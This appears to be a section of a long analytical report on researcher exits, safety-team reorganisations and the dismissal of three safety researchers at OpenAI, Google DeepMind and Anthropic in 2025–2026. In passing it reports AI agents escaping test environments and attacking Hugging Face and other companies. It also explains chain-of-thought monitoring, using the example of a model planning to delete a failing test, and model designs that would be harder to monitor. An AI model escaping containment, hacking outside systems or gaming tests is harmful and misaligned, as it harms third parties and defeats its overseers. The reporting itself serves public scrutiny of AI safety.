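Tworek also praised Anthropic for its focus and for achieving so much in coding with fewer people and less computing power than its rivals. This praise is in tension with his criticism of OpenAI, because Altman was demanding focus too.

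### Does most computing power still go to research?

Chen told the Financial Times that foundational research still used most of OpenAI's computing power and included hundreds of projects that researchers had proposed themselves. On the podcast he had claimed only that exploration used more computing power than training the finished models. That comparison leaves out the computing power used to answer ChatGPT users' questions. He gave no figures for either claim.

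Chen and the researchers who complained could both be right, because OpenAI could use most of its computing power for research and still refuse most researchers outside the main programme. Suppose it has 100 units and uses 60 for long-term research, of which 55 go to finding better ways to build language models. If 100 of the 300 projects share the other five research units, each gets 0.05 units on average, which is too little for a team that needs one unit to test its idea.

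It would help to know what share of compute went to projects outside language models in, say, 2023 and 2026. A steep fall would support the researchers' complaint that the company had changed. If the share had always been small, the complaints might mainly reflect a larger research staff competing for it.

### Exits over publication, advertising and distressed users

The Financial Times listed the economist Tom Cunningham and the safety researcher Andrea Vallone among those who had left over the new strategy. But Cunningham left in September 2025, before both Gemini 3 and the code red. His complaint also had little to do with computing power, since studying AI's effect on jobs requires little of it.

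In a farewell message, he wrote that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, citing WIRED. At least one other team member left. NDTV Profit mentions reports that OpenAI had become more restrictive about publishing research that implied AI might harm the economy.

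These accounts resemble the 2020 complaints about Google, but the evidence is weaker, because reporters in the Google case could compare a draft with the published paper. A similar comparison at OpenAI would show whether managers were suppressing results or asking economists to provide better support for them. Two exits from one team suggest that Cunningham was not the only unhappy person.

Zoë Hitzig, another researcher, left over advertising. Altman had only postponed OpenAI's advertising plans in his memo. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and money, and a company that sells advertisements has a financial reason to use this information and to keep people talking. OpenAI also badly needed revenue, so its interest in advertising, and the departure of someone who objected to it, can be explained without a power struggle. Other researchers could treat advertising as outside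 their work. When an interviewer asked Tworek about it, he said, "It's a business strategy, and I work on training models."

Vallone's work was more closely tied to the product. She had founded the Model Policy team and spent her last year at OpenAI studying how models should respond to users who were emotionally dependent or showed signs of mental distress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Some users, including teenagers, had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and several families had sued.

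People familiar with Vallone's exit may have called the task "impossible" because of ChatGPT's scale. If one in a thousand of its weekly users were at risk, that would be 800,000 people, and a model that responded well to 99% of them would still fail 8,000. Altman was also asking staff to make ChatGPT more personal, which might well make some users more attached to it. Vallone hasn't said that this was why she left, and at Anthropic she could continue working on model risks under Jan Leike, who had also moved there from OpenAI in 2024.

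### Safety moves under research

OpenAI's safety organisation changed twice in 2026. In February, Platformer reported that the company had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven members elsewhere. Data Phoenix reported that a spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation and said the members would do similar work in their new roles.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes Mission Alignment as the successor to Superalignment, which overstates what OpenAI lost when it closed Mission Alignment. The team advocated for OpenAI's mission within the company but did not test models or work out how to control them.

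Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, and it was unclear whether he would have a team. He announced in July that he was leaving. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) reports that he had been considering leaving for some time and thought it possible to work on AI safety outside a frontier lab. He may have concluded that he had little influence left at OpenAI, but he didn't criticise its leaders.

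The second change affected people with more responsibility for releases. Johannes Heidecke had run safety systems since Lilian Weng left in 2024, and his work included the dangerous-capability evaluations that OpenAI's release rules depend on. In July 2026 Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, then head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain temporarily took over his job. Heidecke may have objected to the new arrangement, or Chen may have designed it knowing that he wanted to leave.

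Part of Chen's explanation, in a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), was that OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them sooner, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches.

There is a good case for this. A tester who first sees a model two weeks before release can recommend a delay or an extra filter. If she works alongside the people training it, she can ask them to change the training months earlier, when changes are easier to make and nobody has announced a release date. Superalignment's history also supports Chen, because it was a separate team and still didn't get the chips OpenAI had promised. Glaese can argue for safety work within the organisation that allocates computing power.

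According to The Next Web, critics of the merger think that safety staff inside a research organisation have less independence and leverage to delay or block a product. If a test goes badly in the week before a launch, the tester now has to persuade a manager who is also responsible for research and may want the launch to go ahead. Testers who helped shape a model's training would also be judging their own work.

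OpenAI's release rules didn't give safety staff a formal veto, so the merger didn't take one away. But it could change the information that reaches the advisory group and the chief executive. A research manager who dislikes a report might ask for another round of tests or a milder summary before passing it on.

Both sides could be right about the effects, because safety staff might improve many models during training and also delay fewer launches. Outsiders who noticed fewer delays would not know whether the models had become safer or the testers had become more reluctant to object. They could tell from a record of what testers asked for and how often research managers agreed.

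Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites a WIRED report that the alignment teams were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when it emerged that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. In the worst of these incidents, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July, within days of the first reports of the teams' merger. The merger is very unlikely to have caused the attack, because it was too recent to have changed how the company built the agents. The disruption could still have slowed the response.

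David Robinson, who resigned later, around the beginning of October, was more openly critical and faulted OpenAI's culture around risk, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, officially for mishandling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

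### The executive exits of summer 2026

Heidecke and Achiam left during wider turnover among OpenAI's senior staff. The table draws on Expansión, Axios, PYMNTS and Lightcap's announcement.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | Who | Job | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Fidji Simo | Head of applications | Chronic illness; became a part-time adviser |
| July | Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | — |
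| July | Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist | Had been considering it for some time |
| July | Sandhini Agarwal | Former leader of safety teams | — |
| 11 August | Brad Lightcap | Former chief operating officer | Starting a company |
| 13 August | Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | OpenAI appointed a successor from outside |
| August | Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | — |

An anonymous source told Axios that the executive departures were a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". This can't be true of all of them, since Simo was ill and Dresser, who had been in her job for only eight months, was hardly long overdue for removal. The source may have been right about someone else, but Axios gives no examples of poor performance, and a supporter of the new leadership would have reason to describe the exits this way.

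Greg Brockman gained the most. He had taken over product work when Simo went on medical leave in April, and he kept it after she left. CNBC called him OpenAI's new second-in-command, according to PYMNTS. Axios reported that he hoped to build a leadership team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses before OpenAI went public. The new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, had helped run the cybersecurity company Wiz.

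After Simo and Lightcap left, OpenAI had fewer senior people with the standing to disagree with Brockman and Altman, whether or not anyone intended this. Nobody has reported a fight between Brockman and the executives who left, and replacing the head of sales before a listing is an ordinary commercial decision.

### The end of the separate robotics team

In November 2026 OpenAI broke up its separate robotics team. Fortune reported that robotics research would move to Chen's organisation, and applied robotics and hardware to Brockman's (cited in Ryan, *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*). That week, OpenAI's booth at a robotics conference in Austin was empty. The company had also wound down its robotics work in 2020, before restarting it in 2024.

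OpenAI said that robotics remained part of its long-term strategy. It had first expected robots to benefit from research such as Sora, but now thought its general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could handle the work without a separate team. In a simulation study by the chipmaker Nvidia, an agent based on Astra completed 74.8% of tasks, compared with 51% for the leading specialised models. The result is fairly good evidence that general models can control robots, though real robots must also cope with problems such as worn parts and slippery floors. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI no longer needs to keep its robotics specialists in one team.

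Altman told employees to give up "side quests" while the company reallocated computing power, sought more funding, and prepared for a stock market listing that might come in early 2027.

The technical argument resembles the one Pachocki had made against Tworek, that the existing language models were more promising. Tworek fought the decision, but there is no report of anyone in robotics doing so. Tworek's exit is the only one here that clearly followed from a conflict between research leaders, and even without that conflict his chips would probably have gone to language models.

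The disputes of 2017 and 2023 began with fights over who should run OpenAI. In 2025 and 2026 the leaders already agreed on a commercial plan, and the disputes came from people who wanted an exception to it or objected to what it required of them. The July merger is the hardest change to classify, because faster releases gave Chen an ordinary business reason for it, but the merger also gave research managers more control over the people who might ask them to slow down.

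## Departures at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind and Anthropic also lost well-known researchers in 2025 and 2026, but nobody has reported an open fight over leadership at either company. They are a useful comparison with OpenAI because, if a lab can lose researchers or their confidence without a leadership dispute, some of what happened at OpenAI might have happened without one too.

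### DeepMind's limits on publication

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers it considered strategically sensitive, to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. Researchers found it especially hard to publish work that revealed a commercially valuable technique or exposed weaknesses in a product. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

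A company has a much better case for keeping its techniques secret than for hiding its product's flaws. Hiding flaws mostly protects the company's reputation, and users may need to know about them.

Papers help a researcher's career, so permission to publish is effectively a job benefit, and a delay makes it less valuable. If another group has a 5% chance each month of publishing the same idea, there is a 26% chance that it will publish first during a six-month embargo. An engineer who mainly wants a high salary may not care, but a scientist who wants credit for her ideas may turn down a job at DeepMind or start replying to recruiters.

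The people who care most about publishing leave or never join, and they don't need to argue with a manager first. Those who remain complain less, so the lab's leaders might think that staff have accepted the publication rules. The rules could also help DeepMind keep some people, since rivals can't easily recruit researchers whose papers they haven't seen.

It is unclear how much the embargo contributed to DeepMind's losses. Tom Hurd, founder of the data company Zeki Data, told Nolan that the lab's hiring and retention had worsened while it was tightening its publication rules. But five current and former employees told her that people had recently left because of large cash offers from rivals, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, sinking morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. People leaving DeepMind most often went to Anthropic, Meta and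 OpenAI, and OpenAI had also lost researchers who complained about limits on publishing.

The embargo may still have mattered by removing an advantage DeepMind had over its rivals. If DeepMind no longer offers much more freedom to publish than they do, a researcher choosing between them will give more weight to salary and shares, where DeepMind may offer less.

DeepMind was also becoming more commercial. Nolan describes a lab increasingly organised around improving and selling Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. A former engineer told her that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Competition with OpenAI and Anthropic probably caused both this shift and the embargo on papers, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing people whose papers fell under the embargo with people in other fields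 would help only a little, because rivals were also making their biggest offers to specialists in generative AI.

### The exits of summer 2026

In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known researchers within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper went to Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. Southern (2026) reported the moves together in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, but they may have had little in common.

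Nolan does not give Jumper's or Shazeer's reasons for leaving. The shift towards Gemini could help explain Jumper's move. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the previous year, some to Gemini and others to subjects such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion, so he may have had fewer old colleagues to stay for. A complaint that the company neglected long-term science would fit Shazeer less well, because he was already helping to lead the work that Google had put first.

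Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper to Anthropic. Their departures are consistent with turnover contagion, though Anthropic could have recruited all three separately.

In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to found a company called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The same afternoon, Hassabis said he would give up daily control of DeepMind and become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over operations. Nolan reports no quarrel behind the changes, and the company may simply have preferred to announce them together.

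Leaving had also become easier for researchers of this standing. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left earlier in 2026 after nearly 13 years and raised $1.1 billion in his new company's first funding round. Someone who can raise that much has little need to spend months arguing for computing power inside Google. In Hirschman's terms, easy exit makes voice less attractive, so a lab could lose many of its most independent scientists without much open conflict. Google did not respond to Nolan's questions about Zeki's findings.

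### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 and published the letter he had sent to his colleagues. In the letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, including AI and bioweapons. He also said he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation, where he said people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

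NE Herald's *'World in peril'* points out that Sharma cited no specific incidents or decisions in his letter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* interprets the letter as suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, and makes its own connection to the company's defence work and its acceptance of money from authoritarian regimes. Sharma wrote that there was pressure and that it was hard to resist, which could be true whether Anthropic usually resists it or usually gives in.

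Sharma was proud of his recent work on internal transparency, which he described as helping Anthropic live by its values. This suggests that he had some success in changing the company from within before he left. Jan Leike's complaints about OpenAI in 2024 were much more specific than Sharma's. Sharma's letter is reasonable evidence that a senior safety researcher was uneasy, but weak evidence that Anthropic neglected safety.

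### The promise to pause

Later in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its responsible scaling policy, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). The 2023 policy had committed the company not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, so it might have had to stop even if its competitors carried on. The new version put more weight on regular reports about the risks of Anthropic's models, including risks that rivals' models would pose anyway.

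A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops while the others continue, less careful companies may end up with the most powerful models. But each company can use this argument to justify continuing, even if all of them would prefer to stop. A promise that depends on what rivals do is also weakest in a close race, when the temptation to skip a safeguard is greatest.

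Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of AI companies, said Anthropic was dropping its "veneer of safety". She thought the company's policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm existing chatbots cause. In her view, the old promise was less valuable than Anthropic's admirers believed, so removing it was a smaller loss.

The change matters for research culture because staff who wanted to delay a model could previously cite the company's promise to stop if a required protection was missing. Now they may have to persuade executives that stopping is wise. Some people had probably joined Anthropic partly because of that promise. Their contracts stayed the same, but an important part of the job had changed, as it had for scientists who joined DeepMind to publish.

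The evidence that Anthropic weakened a safety commitment is in one respect stronger than the evidence that OpenAI broke its promise to the Superalignment team, because Anthropic removed its commitment in a published policy, while the claim that OpenAI fell short comes mainly from anonymous sources. Anthropic was more open about what it was doing, and withdrawing a promise before it applies is less serious than breaking it once it does, but Anthropic no longer deserves credit for the commitment it removed.

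### Staff influence over the Pentagon deal

Anthropic was also in conflict with the US government in 2026 over limits on the Defense Department's use of its models. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a clash with senior officials. A chief executive negotiating such a deal has to consider whether researchers he can't easily replace would accept it.

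Curi does not say what the researchers demanded or whether the company changed any terms for them. The executives may even have welcomed their opposition. If Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, already wanted strict limits, he could have used the risk of resignations as a bargaining point. The episode would be better evidence of staff power if researchers had forced him to reject terms he was ready to sign.

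### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

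Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the researcher thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. He also claimed that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private.

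In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared it would have to later, because a company under pressure to race would "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped his colleagues justify pushing ahead.

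He told the Wall Street Journal that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and believed its safety efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. If he is right, replacing Anthropic's leaders would not solve the problem.

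Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had limited experience of how it made decisions. But he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value before its stock-market listing. He still had equity in OpenAI, but he criticized OpenAI's staff more harshly than Anthropic's, and the slowdown he wanted could reduce the value of both companies.

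Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024, and called the two posts nearly identical. Leike's is better evidence of a problem inside a lab, because he described shortages that he said had already affected his team, while Coxon mainly warned about where competition between labs would lead.

### What his colleagues agreed with

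Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what Coxon had written. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science, as writing "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He also stressed that the risk from existing models was low.

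Samuel Marks, who led work on overseeing AI systems, posted in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He wrote that companies continued because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic seriously feared a catastrophe and that nobody there knew how to rule one out. In the passages that Nolan and Axios quote, Coxon called the company irresponsible, but neither Hubinger nor Marks went that far. Hubinger said it was trying its best, which suggests he disagreed with Coxon. Curi accurately writes that several colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns, but they may not have agreed that he was right to leave.

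An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson also said the responsible scaling policy set out when the company would slow development or strengthen safeguards, although Anthropic had removed its firmest promise from that policy seven months earlier.

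On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow frontier development. Coxon's resignation may have influenced when he published it, but was unlikely to be the main cause. OpenAI's chief scientist had just called for a slower pace, and models from both companies had broken into outside systems that summer. Anthropic had also paused some evaluations before Coxon left.

Anthropic still went ahead with its listing on 19 November. Its filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Investors could see this as an advantage over competitors, but it is also an early form of what Coxon had warned about. On the day of the listing, he spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters.

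### Tolerated dissent or lost confidence?

Hubinger and Marks criticised the state of AI safety under their own names while holding senior jobs. That is some evidence of tolerance, particularly since the OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 did so anonymously. But saying that AI might kill everyone does not much challenge Anthropic, which itself warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its listing documents. Hubinger's estimate was not especially unusual either. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the risk of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when asked about losing control of AI.

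A harder test would be whether a junior researcher could publicly call a particular release reckless and still have the same prospects a year later. Hubinger is difficult to replace, so his experience may be weak evidence of how someone junior would be treated.

A critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after people criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. If so, the silence of earlier leavers who signed them doesn't show that they were content, just as it didn't at OpenAI.

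The best evidence of lost confidence comes from anonymous sources. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees of frontier labs thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Mills doesn't separate Anthropic's employees from OpenAI's, so her article can't show how common these views were at either company.

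The named researchers mostly described an unsolved problem, while Mills's anonymous sources criticised the people in charge. This could mean that Anthropic's staff feel free to discuss extinction but not Amodei's judgment, or Mills's sources may only have needed anonymity to talk about unreleased models. Asking the same employees about their leaders both openly and anonymously would help to show which is right, because a large gap between their answers would suggest that they hold back when they are named.

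Measuring confidence would require a different question, such as whether staff expect executives to delay a profitable model if its testers object. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security, but did not say whether objections from staff had played a part. If they had, the delay would be good evidence that raising objections worked. A delay that executives had already planned would show that they took security seriously, but not that they listened to dissent.

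The survey would have to follow the same people over time. Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 employees, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company as saying that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture. Average confidence in the leaders could therefore fall without anyone changing their mind, because newer staff never had much confidence in them. The listing also makes resignations harder to interpret, because an employee who resigns once she can sell her shares may have lost faith in Amodei or may simply have enough money to stop working.

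## Staff protest and three dismissals at OpenAI, June to November 2026

OpenAI researchers objected to political donations by the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation. A super PAC is an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Brockman had promised $50 million in total, but in the autumn of 2026 he withdrew his pledge of the remaining $25 million. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same week.

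### The donation that Brockman dropped

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC. On 1 June, the company published a post distancing itself from the group. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the post for employees.

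Staff were pleased with the post, but it may not have settled the question of OpenAI's ties to Leading the Future as fully as they thought. OpenAI said it neither funded nor directed the super PAC, but according to Transformer, one of the group's operatives had described the company as a "corporate funder" with "a say". The operative may have been exaggerating, or may have thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's.

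Seven employees then gave more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules, according to a WIRED report relayed in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). This is about $31,000 each, but less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given. The donations were too small to match Leading the Future's budget, so they mattered mainly as a public sign that the seven disagreed with their president.

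Lovely's report is based on internal Slack messages. An Arabic summary of it, Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), says staff warned managers that Brockman's support for the group was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to rivals such as Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, that Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction".

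The staff's objections probably influenced Brockman, since staff had complained for months and he gave a reason much like theirs. But OpenAI was also preparing for a stock-market listing, and the public had become more worried about AI after the attack on Hugging Face in July. He might have reached the same decision even if nobody at the company had complained. The super PAC kept the first $25 million, and having "no plans" leaves him free to give more later.

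### How much influence researchers had

Staff also protested against OpenAI's own policies. Curi reports that researchers and other employees said they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. A spokesperson said staff debated policy a lot, but the company's positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology.

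More than 1,000 employees of AI companies also backed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. It is apparently the letter that Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, signed over the summer. In September both Dario Amodei and Sam Altman endorsed the idea of pacing. It is hard to tell how much the petition influenced them, since their endorsements also followed the summer's incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The petition was also fairly easy for a chief executive to support, because no company has to slow down until there is an agreement.

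Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that public and staff pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He attributes this to the many people at the companies who want to do the right thing, and to the companies' fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire researchers. He wants more employees to object loudly, and some to resign.

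Some people in Washington agree that the researchers have this power but dislike the result. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. Others complained that AI companies opposed proposals at some points and supported them at others. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and citing the voluntary accord it had just signed.

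The complaint is partly reasonable, because a policymaker who makes a deal with Altman needs to know that his staff won't undo it. But a company would look just as inconsistent if it had changed its mind because its models had started breaking into other companies. Curi's sources also said that executives had adapted to the public backlash and safety incidents, and that companies now expected some regulation and wanted to shape it.

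An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers, which supports Wiblin's claim about fear. One of Wiblin's examples supports the claim less well. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from requiring safety tests and incident reports. After heavy criticism online, the company said it would rewrite that part, though Wiblin thought the promised changes were too small. Outside criticism seems to have been enough to get this concession, without any reported threat of resignations.

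### What the three researchers were working on

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang worked on problems including monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why from its chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out. For example, a model that has to fix a program that fails a test might write that deleting the test would be easier. A person or a second model reading this can catch the plan before the first model carries it out.

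In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this "rare glimpse" into how AI agents make decisions. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Developers had models write out their steps because it improved the answers, and this happened to make the models easy to monitor. A new design might let a model do more of the work in its internal calculations, as numbers that people cannot easily read. It could be cheaper or more capable, but a monitor would have less text to check. Any lab that rejected the design might fall behind one that adopted it, so the researchers wanted the companies to agree on limits.

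Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation from late October, describes how they pursued this. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid less readable designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

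By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

Korbak had a second reason to deal with Greenblatt. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, investigate. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

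### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but said he was worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody could monitor.

Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team questioned Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear.

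About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

On 8 October the three published a letter disputing their dismissals. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that they sent it to board members and to several bodies responsible for OpenAI's safety and mission, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve monitorability, and to let its researchers talk openly with safety experts elsewhere. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They also said they had coordinated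 with board members and senior executives about their outside contacts.

The Indian Express (2026) reproduces the 9 October reply from OpenAI's research leaders. The two sides agreed on much of the policy but disagreed about why the three had been dismissed. The leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that preserving monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry, and said that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

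The table lists what the researchers say OpenAI told them or suspected them of, along with their replies. It draws on the Journal's investigation, The Indian Express and Engadget.

| Who | Reason or suspicion | The researcher's reply | What OpenAI has said since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with METR through channels OpenAI had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and he got no details and nothing in writing | It had not approved Signal, but his use of it was not the only reason |
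| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets | No details about him individually |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately | The access itself was not a problem |
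| All three | They gave Greenblatt information about the design of OpenAI's models | They never shared confidential information outside the company and were not the source of the article | It found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter describes |

Greenblatt also denied giving reporters confidential information. METR has since hired him.

By late October OpenAI had not publicly identified the sensitive information, the rule each person had broken, or the larger breach of trust. It had also not said whether it had found out who talked to The Information. The Journal doesn't report what happened to the other people OpenAI questioned. If they had contacted outsiders in the same way and kept their jobs because they were less critical, the researchers' account would look much stronger.

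Wiblin thought OpenAI's stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they differed from person to person although all three lost their jobs at the same hour. I don't find this very convincing. One investigation can uncover different violations, and an employer may hold the meetings at the same time so that nobody can warn the others. The company's explanation of Wang's case is a bigger problem, because it apparently told her that she had accessed someone else's email too often, then told the Journal that it didn't object to the access. That leaves her without a public reason for her dismissal.

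The researchers' denials don't settle the matter either, because they could honestly believe they had shared nothing confidential while OpenAI considered some of what they shared confidential. The disappearing messages make this harder to check, since Korbak and his colleagues can't show what they wrote. Korbak called such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone.

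OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private. This normally protects the employee, but these three have already discussed their dismissals in public, so the silence now mostly protects the company. OpenAI may have legal reasons for it, or a full explanation might reveal the design it wants to keep secret. In the second case, someone outside management could review the dismissals without making the design public. A similar silence hurt OpenAI's directors after they dismissed Altman in 2023.

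California's whistleblower law might cover some of the researchers' warnings to managers, but it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the parties employees may report to.

### Secrecy and outside checks

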